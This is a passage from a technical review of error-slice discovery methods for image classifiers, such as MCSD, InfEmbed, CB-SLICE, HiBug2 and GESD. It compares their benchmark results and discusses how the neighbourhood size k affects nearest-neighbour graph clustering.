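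Yu and colleagues base their measure on the common assumption that image features lie near a thin, curved surface, or manifold, rather than filling all 512 dimensions. Two points on different folds of this surface can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. A nearest-neighbour graph approximates the surface because its edges join only nearby points. Nguyen and Nguyen use a graph for much the same reason, but they follow paths, whereas Yu and colleagues count edges.

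Let qᵢⱼ be 1 if image j is among the k nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice S with |S| members is

MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S.

This score is the average number of a member's k nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. With k = 10 the maximum is 10, and a score of 8.09 means that, on average, about eight of a member's ten nearest neighbours are also members.

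The whole dataset always reaches the maximum, because no edge leads out of it. Scores are therefore comparable only between slices of equal size, and Yu and colleagues keep the sizes equal. To test the measure, they drew random sets of 150 photographs from several groups in CelebA. The average compactness was 0.07 for all photographs, 0.35 for blond people, 0.38 for blond women and about 3.2 for blond men, so it rose each time a group became more specific. Variance, the usual measure of spread, should fall when a group becomes more specific, but it rose from 36.2 for blond people to 39.6 for blond men. These results are fairly modest evidence for compactness, because any trait encoded in the features will bring photographs that share it closer together than chance would, and the features strongly encode hair colour and sex.

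### Choosing a slice with MCSD

Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery (MCSD) is the algorithm that Yu and colleagues built around this measure. It gives each of the n images a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves the problem

maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn.

The first sum is the total loss in the slice and the second is the number of edges inside it. The user sets λ, how much an edge counts relative to loss, and α, the largest share of the data that the slice may take up. The objective contains products of two unknowns, so this is a quadratic programme, which a commercial solver handles. The αn images with the largest weights become the slice. Yu and colleagues then train a small network to separate the slice from the other images by their features, and use it as the slicing function for the test set.

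Every image has exactly k outgoing edges, so for a slice of fixed size, maximising the edges that stay inside it also minimises the edges that leave it. Yu and colleagues prove that adding a separate penalty for outgoing edges would only change the value of λ.

To find a second slice, the user removes the first from the data and runs the algorithm again. On the photographs of blond people, the second run returned women in a vintage style, while the images in Domino's second-worst slice had nothing more specific in common than being of women. Every run returns αn images, whether or not a weakness remains, so someone has to judge when the slices are no longer informative. By contrast, an error graph with no large component yields no pattern.

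### Density and connectivity on one example

An invented case shows how far apart the two definitions can be. Take 1,000 photographs of one class, of which the classifier gets 50 wrong, and let k = 10, M = 10 and α = 2%, so that MCSD returns 20 images. Consider three groups of 20:

- The band consists of 20 tilted photographs in single file, all misclassified. Each has the error before it and the error after it among its ten nearest neighbours, and its other neighbours are correctly classified photographs outside the band.
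- The dark clump consists of 20 photographs with dark backgrounds whose nearest neighbours all lie within the clump. The classifier gets eight of them wrong.
- The beach clump is just as tight, and the classifier gets all 20 right.

The remaining 22 errors lie scattered elsewhere. Count each error as a loss of 1 and set λ to 1.

| Group | Errors | Edges inside | Compactness | Failure pattern? | MCSD's objective |
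|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 20 | 38 | 1.9 | yes | 58 |
| Dark clump | 8 | 200 | 10 | no | 208 |
| Beach clump | 0 | 200 | 10 | no | 200 |

The connectivity criterion selects the band, whose 20 linked errors exceed the minimum size, but not the dark clump, which has only eight. The density criterion selects the dark clump and misses the band, so each criterion overlooks a real weakness. The classifier fails on 40% of the dark photographs, eight times its average rate. For a typical member of the band, two of the ten nearest neighbours are errors, four times the average.

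The beach clump shows a danger in the objective. It contains no errors at all and still scores far above the band, because nothing in the quadratic programme requires the slice's loss to exceed the average by ε. If the user removed the dark clump and ran MCSD again, the beach clump would outscore the band unless λ were below about 0.12. (The loss that networks use in training can be well above 1 for a confident mistake, so the critical value of λ would differ in practice.)

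Yu and colleagues guard against this when they choose λ. In their case studies, they try seven values between 0.5 and 3. For each one, they search half of the validation images, apply the resulting slicing function to the other half, and measure accuracy and compactness there. They then use the margin ε to filter the results, keeping only the values of λ whose slice is at least 15 percentage points less accurate than the whole, and choose the one with the highest compactness. On dcbench, they fix λ at 1.

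They set α from experience, at 5% if there are fewer than 5,000 validation images and 1% otherwise. For the 3,056 blond people in the CelebA validation set, this gives a slice of about 153. The effect of these settings is large:

| Setting | Accuracy on the slice | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, α = 5% | 18.1% | 3.71 |
| λ = 2, α = 5% (chosen) | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| λ = 3, α = 5% | 45.1% | 7.99 |
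| λ = 2, α = 1% | 19.2% | 3.31 |
| λ = 2, α = 10% | 48.9% | 8.07 |
| λ = 2, α = 30% | 67.7% | 7.54 |

The main advantage of a region over a failure pattern is that it has an error rate, but here that rate depends heavily on a size the user picked in advance. An accuracy of 34% on this slice describes these 5% of the images, and we can't tell from it where the weakness ends. Connected groups also depend on settings, but once k and M are fixed, the data determine their sizes.

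### Results on dcbench

Yu and colleagues ran MCSD and the three earlier methods on the public settings of dcbench, with CLIP features throughout.

| Method | Precision-at-10, correlation | Precision-at-10, rare | Precision-at-10, noisy-label | Compactness, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% | 4.78, 2.67, 4.20 |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 4.14, 4.06, 5.53 |
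| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 2.93, 1.59, 3.30 |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 6.22, 7.81, 8.71 |

The compactness scores are weak evidence of which method is best, because MCSD maximises compactness and the others do not. Precision-at-10 is a fair test because it depends on labels that MCSD does not use. On this measure, MCSD leads Domino by about nine to eleven percentage points on all three kinds of slice. It also leads on precision-at-25, so the result does not depend only on the first ten images. These results are the best evidence that counting edges in a neighbour graph helps to find groups that people would recognise. Even so, on correlation slices, more than half of the top ten images do not belong to the planted slice.

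Yu and colleagues also use these results to defend compactness as a measure, since it ranks the four methods in nearly the same order as precision does, although Spotlight and Domino swap places on correlation slices. This agreement is weak support because there are only four methods, and one of them optimises the measure.

PlaneSpot came first in SpotCheck but comes last here. One possible reason is that its designers built it for the classifier's own activations. Another is that the blindspots in SpotCheck consist almost entirely of errors, so the classifier's confidence separates them cleanly, while a slice in dcbench may contain many correct images. Rankings of these methods seem to depend on the benchmark at least as much as on the method.

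### Faces, chest X-rays and street scenes

In the CelebA study, Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, found the most compact slice of blond people's photographs, with a compactness of 8.09 against 6.07 for Domino and 5.71 for Spotlight. Spotlight's slice had the lowest accuracy, at 26.3%, against 33.8% for MCSD and 34.6% for Domino. Yu and colleagues accept a slice with higher accuracy than Spotlight's because they only need the accuracy to be low enough, and beyond that they want the slice to be easy to interpret. The sampled pictures partly support this choice, since all the faces from MCSD's slice were men's, compared with somewhat more than half from Domino's.

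Results on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, were less clear. The classifier had to tell ill patients from healthy ones, and it correctly identified only 45.5% of the ill patients. MCSD and Domino both returned slices of ill patients with 31.5% accuracy, and Spotlight returned one with 19.5%. The images sampled from MCSD's slice were all frontal views, but these are the standard kind of chest X-ray, so the view may not be what makes these patients difficult to classify. Among healthy patients, overall accuracy was 91.0%, while accuracy in MCSD's slice was 63.3%. The images sampled from this slice were all side views from the left, which suggests that the classifier mistakes something about side views for illness.

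Because MCSD needs only a loss for each image, it also works where predictions are not simply right or wrong. Yu and colleagues applied it to a program that locates pedestrians and traffic lights in street scenes. For both kinds of object, the images sampled from the slice were all taken at night, and the program's average precision was lower than usual. For pedestrians, it was 53.8%, compared with the usual 71.4%. Using Definition 3.1 here would first require deciding how badly placed a predicted box must be to count as an error.

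MCSD is slower than the other methods, but not by enough to matter at this scale. It took 171 seconds on the 16,811 validation photographs of people who are not blond, compared with 93 for Spotlight and 26 for Domino.

### Collecting data for the weak slice

A description such as "blond men" is useful if it tells developers which photographs to collect. Yu and colleagues simulated collecting them by moving validation images into the training set and retraining the classifier three times. For blond people, they added every man, using CelebA's labels. For people who are not blond, they added the images in the slice, because CelebA has no label for the vintage style. For CheXpert, they added frontal views of ill patients and left side views of healthy ones. In each case, they compared the result with that of adding the same number of random images.

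On CheXpert, accuracy on the worst labelled group rose from 40.3% to 70.1%, an even larger gain than on CelebA. With random images, it reached only 50.0%. Average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.7%, hardly more than the 88.1% with random images.

These gains show that finding the right description helps, but they are weaker evidence for MCSD in particular. CelebA's labels define blond men as a group, so adding every blond man to the training set was bound to help on a measure based on the worst such group. The researchers used only the description they had drawn from MCSD's slice, not its exact boundary, so anyone who had reached the description "blond men" another way would have added the same photographs. Domino's slice might well have been enough, since most of its sampled faces were also men's, but the experiment compared guided collection only with random collection.

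## Error slices as errors with a common cause or a common name

To repair a classifier, developers need a cause to remove or a description of the images to collect, and nearness in a feature space provides neither. Two images can be close because of a trait that played no part in the classifier's mistakes, and a single flaw in the training data can cause mistakes on images that look nothing alike. Some researchers therefore treat errors as one slice only if they have the same cause or fit a description that people can check on other images.

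### Errors traced to the same training images

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) define a coherent slice as one whose errors are "wrong for the same reason". They imagine a classifier trained to detect hip fractures on one hospital's X-rays and then used at another. It may fail on some X-rays because it learned to rely on a trace left by the first hospital's scanner, and on others because the two hospitals treat different kinds of patients. These failures need different fixes, even if the X-rays look alike.

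To make "reason" measurable, the researchers turn to the training images. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test image z would change if someone removed a training image z′ and retrained the classifier:

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which describes how the loss on z responds to small changes in the classifier's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss at the current parameters. The influences of all the training images on z form a vector called the influence explanation of z. A slice is coherent if its members' explanations lie close together.

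With a million training images, each explanation would have a million entries. Wang and colleagues' method, InfEmbed, therefore gives every image a much shorter vector, usually of 100 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of a training image's vector and a test image's vector approximates the influence of the training image on the test image. They prove that two images with similar short vectors have similar explanations. K-means, a standard algorithm, then divides the test images into slices by assigning each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

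If only the classifier's last layer is considered, the similarity between two images reduces to

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′,

where x is an image's feature vector, p its predicted class probabilities and y its true label, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The factor xᵀx′ compares features, much as the geometric methods do, while the other factor compares mistakes. Suppose a necklace detector gives a probability of 0.9 to the wrong answer on two photographs. If it missed a necklace in both, the mistake factor is 1.62. If it missed one necklace and imagined the other, the factor is −1.62, which pushes the photographs apart. Nguyen and Nguyen's edge rule ignores this difference.

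Wang and colleagues also tested whether InfEmbed could find a cause they had planted. Using a dataset of X-rays classified into five age groups, they added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of the mid-puberty group. A classifier trained on these images should do badly on mid-puberty X-rays without the mark. In all three versions, the worst slice consisted of mid-puberty X-rays, and about 80% of the training images that had done most to raise the loss on that slice carried the planted mark. This is better evidence of a shared cause than any similarity between the failed images.

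A search of 5,000 ImageNet test images found 25 slices that met its criteria of at least 25 members and at most 40% accuracy. One contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The most harmful training images came from several classes but all showed a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. Someone searching one class at a time could not have found this group. However, the explanation is the researchers' own interpretation of a few pictures, and they acknowledge that users must work out for themselves which feature did the harm.

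InfEmbed also does well on benchmarks. On the natural images in dcbench, its precision-at-10 was 65% on rare slices (40% for Domino), 55% on correlation slices (45%) and 67% on noisy-label slices (60%). In a partial replication of SpotCheck, it found 91% of the planted blindspots and PlaneSpot found 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's slices matched no blindspot, about twice PlaneSpot's share. InfEmbed found 92% when DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, replaced K-means. The influence vectors therefore seem to matter more than the clustering rule, and a user of Definition 3.1 could build a neighbour graph from them. Doing so would require the training images and the classifier's parameters, which a buyer of a finished classifier may not have.

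### Errors traced to the same concepts

Konforti and colleagues' method, CB-SLICE, looks for causes inside the classifier. It works on a concept bottleneck model, a network with two parts. The first estimates whether each concept in a list, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, is present in the image. The second predicts the class from those estimates alone. A user can overwrite any estimate and see how the prediction changes.

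CB-SLICE examines only misclassified validation images, in three steps:

1. Find the concepts behind the errors. For each image, the software sets each concept to absent and then to present, and measures how far the class probabilities move. It weights each change by the probability that the network had given to that value of the concept. It averages the scores over the errors in each true class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.
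2. Cluster the errors by the network's estimates of those concepts. The software fits a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, with two additional terms that favour clusters whose members share both the true concept values and the predicted ones. Members then tend to have the same concepts wrong.
3. Explain each cluster. The software changes the concepts again and measures how much an image's membership in the cluster changes. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted.

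Because the method can return many slices, Konforti and colleagues rank them by the score

SI = ½ρ × (MC + (1 + SC)/2).

MC is 1 if every member received the same wrong answer and 0 if the wrong answers are spread evenly over all classes. SC, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the members' concept estimates match the slice's centre in direction. The factor ρ = 1 − e^(−N/τ), where N is the slice's effective size and τ is set by the user, lowers the score of small slices. A slice of size τ keeps 63% of its score and one three times as large keeps 95%, whereas the threshold M is an all-or-nothing cut-off.

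The CB-SLICE evaluation used four datasets with two known error slices each. In Waterbirds, the slices are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In CelebA, where the task is to predict a person's sex, they are men with blond hair and women with heavy makeup. In MetaShift, they are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. In MNIST-Sum, the task is to predict the sum of two handwritten digits. The rival methods included Domino, Spotlight, the tag-based method HiBug2, and GEORGE, which clusters a two-dimensional map of the classifier's features within each class. In each cell below, the first figure is precision-at-10 and the second is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the known one.

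| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78%, 70% | 72%, 17% | 22%, 13% | 20%, 25% | 5%, 4% |
| CelebA | 92%, 66% | 63%, 45% | 49%, 17% | 55%, 51% | 0%, 9% |
| MetaShift | 82%, 76% | 70%, 51% | 83%, 69% | 60%, 49% | 20%, 10% |
| MNIST-Sum | 95%, 90% | 44%, 20% | 17%, 9% | 50%, 56% | 5%, 1% |

These results are for bottleneck models whose two parts were trained one after the other. When both parts were trained together, CB-SLICE had the highest precision on all four datasets.

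CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because the list of concepts it receives includes the traits that define most of the known slices, such as the background, blond hair and heavy makeup, while Domino and Spotlight have to find them in the features. Their scores also depend on the set-up. *GH-ESD* reports a precision of 100% for Domino on Waterbirds, compared with 72% here. One possible reason is that Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where the known slices are rare.

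CB-SLICE's explanations are more specific than the names of the known slices. In Waterbirds, the classifier gets about 80% of landbirds on water right, so the background alone cannot explain its failures. In one slice, the classifier mistook landbirds for waterbirds and had wrongly estimated their size as medium. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, as are nearly all of the medium-sized birds beside a lake. In other slices, the classifier got every keyword right but had rarely seen the combination. For example, men with blond hair and without a big nose occur at a rate of about 1.5%, compared with 22% for women with the same features. More photographs of such men should help with this kind of error, while better size estimates are needed for the misjudged landbirds.

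These explanations require concept labels. For Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues used 112 labels for parts of the bird and further labels for the background. They acknowledge that the method may work less well if concepts are missing or wrongly labelled. The method also requires a bottleneck model. Users can build one on top of an ordinary network, but the new model may not make the same mistakes as the original.

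### Tagging first, slicing afterwards

Other researchers don't specify a cause and only require a slice to have a description. Domino and similar methods cluster the images first, then look for words to describe each cluster. According to *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), this order often produces incoherent groups and nonsensical captions, such as "a photo of setup by banana". HiBug2 instead tags every image first and then searches for tags associated with errors, so every slice has a description from the start.

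HiBug2 uses a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. For photographs of bears, these might be the animal's colour, its pose and whether the picture shows anything man-made. The model gives every image one tag for each attribute. A search program then looks for error slices, which are combinations of tags on which the classifier's accuracy is at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy. Adding a tag to a combination never increases the number of matching images, so once a combination matches fewer than ten, the program can skip all its extensions. With combinations of four attributes, this and other shortcuts make the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

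Chen and colleagues applied HiBug2 to 4,250 ImageNet photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. For a ResNet-18 it returned 1,086 error slices. Many of these may be due to chance, because the program examines a great many combinations. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, its accuracy will be at least 20 points lower on about 1 in 20 random sets of ten images. Wrong tags add to the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues argue that a few tagging mistakes by the GPT model hardly change a slice's average, but in a slice of ten images a single wrong tag can shift the accuracy by about ten points.

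Chen and colleagues conclude that error slices with different tags are not necessarily distinct bugs, although they tested this with only one slice. They briefly retrained the ResNet-18 on 20 new photographs of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the tags, such as other white teddy bears, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on slices that shared neither.

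Tags also describe relations poorly. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't identify what is hiding the bicycle, and a simple list of tags can't express that a dumpster looks like a truck. *GH-ESD* addresses this for object detection, where one image may contain both correct and incorrect detections. It replaces tags with hypotheses written as sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and applies them to single objects. A language model writes some hypotheses from general knowledge and others from captions of sample images. A vision-language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each hypothesis.

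The software keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as objects fit it better. It takes the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score, fits straight lines to short stretches of the list and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. A stretch can contain as few as five objects, so chance alone could produce such a slope. The researchers therefore also tried a rank-correlation test with a correction for the number of hypotheses, and it worked about equally well.

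To test the method, three experts described 21 recurring failures of object detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the examples of these and of 21 segmentation failures. On this benchmark, GESD, the sentence-based method reached a precision-at-10 of 73% for object detection, compared with 63% for HiBug2. Its 102 slices covered 90% of the experts' descriptions, while HiBug2 covered 71% with 3,666 slices. Sentences are thus more precise and far quicker to read through, at least for failures that experts have already described.

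### A study with fifteen participants

A description is useful only if the classifier does badly on the images that fit it. Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices lead people to correct descriptions. Their 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. The classifier was a ResNet-18 that detects objects in photographs from COCO, and the researchers planted no errors. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they made four sets of randomly chosen photographs in which the classifier had missed the object.

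Each participant saw 12 of these 60 slices without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice was shown as 20 photographs, with the errors outlined in red. The participant described a group on which the classifier seemed to do badly, marked the photographs that fitted the description and rated how hard the description was to write. Three participants saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

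To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched the description. For the hypothesis to pass, the classifier's accuracy on this sample had to be at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of" the object. They set aside hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136. The new samples came from the same collection as the slices, so they could include photographs that the participant had already seen, which would make some hypotheses look better than they were.

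Of the 136 hypotheses, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino may have had an advantage because it groups photographs by their CLIP features, and the researchers also used CLIP for the check.

The percentages changed considerably when the researchers varied the check:

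| Method of checking | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching photographs against 100 typical ones | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Matching photographs against the whole class | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Photographs that fit the description better than the bare class name, against the whole class | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The methods ranked in the same order, but the overall share of correct hypotheses changed, so the study is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how often users' hypotheses are wrong.

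People found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the photographs, about 13 of 20 compared with 9. But hypotheses that fitted more photographs were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about the two algorithms' slices. All three viewers described the same group for only a quarter of the slices, such as one of broccoli on pizza. For 30%, each viewer described a different group.

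### The completeness problem

Johnson and colleagues were not surprised that a coherent slice often led to a wrong hypothesis. An algorithm that looks for high error rates has an incentive to pick the failures out of a group and leave out the successes. Everyone may agree that a slice shows giraffes behind fences, and the classifier may fail on nearly all of those giraffes, yet it may do perfectly well on most other giraffes behind fences. This is the completeness problem: a classifier can fail on the images in a slice and still do well on all the images that fit the slice's description. (Completeness in this sense has nothing to do with the complete subgraphs of Definition 3.1.)

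Slices that contain correctly classified images are less prone to the problem, but they can still have it. The classifier did almost as badly on the worst group that CelebA's labels define as on the slice that Yu and colleagues found among blond people, so "blond men" describes a real weakness.

Failure patterns are especially prone to this problem, as the example of the ten misclassified tilted photographs showed. The necklace detector's pattern of women with earrings has about 19 members. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,088 photographs in that dataset show earrings. If the classifier's error rate on these were the same 9.4% as on the rest, it would misclassify about 94 of them, and a fifth of those errors would be enough to form the pattern. The 19 known errors establish only that the error rate on photographs with earrings is at least 1.9%. A user who reads the pattern as "the classifier fails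 on women with earrings" therefore has almost no evidence for that statement, even if every picture clearly shows an earring.

CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, so its keywords need the same check. Tag-based methods largely avoid the problem because they gather every image that fits the description before computing the error rate. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* has the same advantage because its comparison within a class covers all the images with an attribute.

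Slices found by any method need to be checked by finding all the images that fit the description, whether or not the classifier got them right, and measuring its accuracy on them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) automates this for text. Someone who notices that a filter has wrongly flagged a few harmless comments about Muslims can have a language model mark every comment in the dataset related to Muslims, including those that never use the word. The labels were only moderately accurate, but a test using them on 26 known slices identified all seven on which the classifier did significantly worse, with one false alarm. Labelling 6,000 comments cost an estimated $0.26 to $9.56 per slice, compared with $432 for human annotators.

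*VISLIX* (2025) offers an interactive version for images. One expert searched for cars in snow and moved a slider until the selection included five false detections and eight missed cars. Choosing the cut-off by looking at the errors brings back the bias that the check is meant to remove, so the user should set the cut-off before seeing the errors.

### Failures without a name

A group of errors can have a common cause even if its description fails the check, because the description may only be too broad. The necklace detector, for example, might do well on earrings in general but badly on large earrings that touch the collar. The landbirds show how this can happen, since the classifier usually labels them correctly against a water background but fails on some whose size it also gets wrong.

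The main objection to named slices is that they miss failures for which nobody has a word or a tag. HiBug2 can find the zoo fences that mislead a bear classifier only because its attributes include man-made objects. Nobody would have proposed a tag for "thin and curved like a clock hand" before looking at the harmful training images. *GH-ESD* acknowledges that its generated hypotheses may be incomplete. The method's precision-at-10 was 62% with only the hypotheses that the language model wrote from general knowledge, and 21% with only those drawn from the images. Much of its success therefore comes from finding failures that a well-informed person could have guessed in advance.

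Benchmarks built from labelled slices hide this weakness because they don't penalise a method for missing an unnamed failure. GESD even replaced the detectors' predictions with correct ones wherever an object belonged to none of the experts' slices.

A fairer test would divide a labelled dataset at random and let each method search one half. People who don't know the classifier's answers would describe every group it returned, and others would mark all the images in the second half that fit each description. A computer would separately mark the images in the second half that lie closest to each group in the feature space. The classifier's error rates on these two sets, compared with its rate on the rest of the same class, would show what kind of group it was:

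- If the error rate is high on the images that fit the description, the named weakness is real.
- If it is ordinary on those images but high on the group's neighbours, the group is a real weakness that the description fails to capture. Many such cases would favour the geometric view.
- If it is ordinary on both, the group was probably an accident.

The researchers would also have to count the named slices that keep a high error rate in the second half but match no connected group in the first, because the geometric view misses these failures. To test for a common cause, they could retrain the classifier on half of a group, as Chen and colleagues did with the teddy bears, and check whether accuracy improves more on the other half than on equally close errors outside the group.

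## How neighbourhood size changes the groups

The user must choose k before joining mutual nearest neighbours into groups. If a small change in k can turn noise into a failure pattern, the pattern is partly a result of that choice. The table below shows how this happens with the nine images on a line. Only k changes, while the images' positions, the classifier's six errors and the threshold M = 3 stay the same.

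| k | Connected groups of errors | Failure pattern | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b}, {c}, {e}, {f}, {h} | none | 0 |
| 2 | {a, b, c}, {e, f}, {h} | {a, b, c} | 1 |
| 3 | {a, b, c}, {e, f}, {h} | {a, b, c} | 1 |
| 4 | {a, b, c, e, f}, {h} | {a, b, c, e, f} | 5 |
| 6 | {a, b, c, e, f, h} | all six errors | no noise left |

(At k = 5 the result depends on a tie, because b and h are equally far from f.)

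Increasing k from 2 to 3 only adds an edge between a and c, which were already in the same group. At k = 4, image e becomes one of c's nearest neighbours, and c was already one of e's, so an edge now connects them. This edge joins two groups that d, a correctly classified image, had kept apart. The SNR rises from 1 to 5, although the classifier and its mistakes haven't changed. At k = 6, h also joins the group, although its two closest neighbours are both correctly classified.

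Raising k never removes an edge, since two images that are among each other's three nearest neighbours are also among each other's four nearest. A group of connected errors can therefore only gain members or merge with another group. For a fixed M, the SNR never falls as k rises. The number of patterns can rise when a small group reaches M members, or fall when two patterns merge. Nguyen and Nguyen point out that a high enough k merges all the errors into one pattern.

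As k increases, errors join into groups in an order determined by the data. The choice of k determines how far this grouping goes, so an SNR means little unless k is known.

Nguyen and Nguyen describe k as the coherence the user requires, with a smaller k giving tighter groups. This is true within one dataset. But k sets a number of neighbours, not a distance, so in a sparse part of the feature space, an image's seventh-nearest neighbour may look nothing like it.

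### Keeping clusters whole and keeping them apart

Mathematicians have studied whether there is a correct value of k for a simpler problem, in which the images are a random sample from several dense regions separated by empty space. With a good k, the images from each region form exactly one connected component of the graph.

Brito, Chávez and colleagues (1997) showed in *Connectivity of the mutual k-nearest-neighbor graph in clustering and outlier detection* that a k of the order of log n is enough as the number of images, n, tends to infinity. Nguyen and Nguyen cite this as a recommendation. The natural logarithm of 6,000 is about 8.7, but "of the order of" allows any constant factor, so the smallest k in their experiments, 7, and the largest, 24, both fit the rule. The rule therefore can't help a user choose between them.

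Maier and colleagues went further and asked which k is best. A good k has to meet two opposing demands:

- Each region must stay in one piece. This takes many edges, so it favours a high k.
- No edge may lead from one region to another. This favours a low k.

They prove that, for large n, any k between c₁ log n and c₂n very probably meets both requirements. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the shape, density and spacing of the regions.

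For the first demand, they imagine covering a region with small balls. If every ball contains an image, and every image has edges to all the images in the neighbouring balls, then a path can cross the region from ball to ball. Large balls are more likely to contain an image, but small ones are easier to link. With a suitable ball size, the bound on the probability that the region falls apart shrinks exponentially as k grows. For the second demand, no image's k-th nearest neighbour may be as far away as the next region, and the bound on the probability of this failure grows with k. Balancing the two bounds gives

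k = 1 + (n − 1) · ρ / (2 + t / (4ᵈ p_max)).

Here d is the number of dimensions, and t and p_max are the lowest and highest densities in the region. The distance to the next region is u, and ρ is a lower bound on the probability that a random image falls within u of a given point in the region. The fraction t / (4ᵈ p_max) is at most a quarter, so the best k is roughly half the expected number of images within u of a point in the sparsest part of the region.

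That number grows in proportion to n, and so does the best k. Maier and colleagues call this surprising because they had expected the best k to grow as log n. The smallest k that holds a region together is of order log n. A higher k connects the region more securely and does no harm until the neighbourhoods start to reach the next region. Maier and colleagues advise choosing k as large as computing power allows.

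Maier, Hein and von Luxburg examined how wide the safe range of k can be in earlier simulations, reported in *Cluster Identification in Nearest-Neighbor Graphs*. They drew points from two discs of radius 1 that were 0.5 apart and recorded which values of k made each disc a single component of the mutual graph. They repeated this 100 times for each sample size.

| Points | Smallest k that worked (average) | Largest k that worked (average) | k chosen from the bounds |
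|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.2 | 41.0 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 71.7 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 8.5 | 309.3 | 213 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 596.6 | 425 |

The lower limit on k hardly changes as the sample grows, while the upper limit grows almost as fast as the sample. With 5,000 points, almost any k from 10 to 280 gives the same two groups, so the user's choice barely matters. However, the researchers needed to know the true gap between the discs to calculate the last column.

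The theory also shows that the mutual graph is better than the symmetric graph for finding only the most significant cluster, meaning one that is far from the others and fairly even in density. Images in a dense region usually have all their nearest neighbours inside it, so a sparse region usually cannot link to them in the mutual graph. Whether the mutual graph identifies a region therefore depends on that region alone, whereas in the symmetric graph it depends on the region that is hardest to separate. For finding all the clusters, the bounds show no real difference between the two graphs, and the symmetric graph did better in simulations because it keeps clusters connected better. Nguyen and Nguyen want to find as many failure patterns as possible, so this part of the theory gives little support to their choice of the mutual graph.

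Uneven density is a further difficulty. Suppose one kind of photograph has a crowded core and a sparse edge. Few links between the two are mutual, so the edge can split off from the core. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning*, study a related procedure that finds clusters at every level of density. Their guarantee for nearest-neighbour graphs requires k to be at least a constant times

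(Λ/λ) · d log n,

where Λ is the highest density anywhere in the data and λ is the lowest density in and just around the clusters in question. They also show why the guarantee has to depend on this ratio. If ordinary photographs are packed fifty times as densely as an unusual kind, the k required for the unusual kind is fifty times what it would be with even density. Error slices often consist of unusual images, so this is a practical problem.

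None of these results gives a usable number for image features. Maier and colleagues prove their result only for k above

4ᵈ⁺¹ · (p_max/t) · log(2 · 8ᵈ · p_max · V · n),

where V is the region's volume. With 512 features, 4ᵈ⁺¹ alone has 309 digits. Even with ten dimensions it exceeds four million, far more than the number of images in any of these validation sets. The formula is also much too cautious. For the two discs with 5,000 points it requires a k of about 811, when in the simulation 9 was usually enough and 811 would have joined the discs. The theory explains what goes wrong when k is too low or too high, but a user still has to find the safe range by experiment.

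### What deleting the correct images does

None of these theorems accounts for deleting the correctly classified images. Maier and colleagues also delete points in their procedure for noisy data, but they choose them by the density around each point, not by a classifier's predictions.

Half of the theory still holds after the deletion. Removing images never creates an edge, so errors from two regions that were separate in the full graph are still separate in the error graph. But a region that was connected in the full graph may split into separate groups, as the chain from a to f does at k = 2 when d is removed.

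Suppose the classifier fails on a share q of the images in a region, and the errors are spread evenly through it. Each error then keeps only about a share q of its edges, so the user would have to multiply k by about 1/q to give it as many neighbours as it had before the deletion. That is 2.5 times the original k if the classifier fails on 40% of the images, and ten times if it fails on 10%. A k that large might link the region to the next one.

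A low k therefore favours regions where the classifier fails often, which partly makes up for Definition 3.1 not setting a minimum error rate. Raising k weakens this effect.

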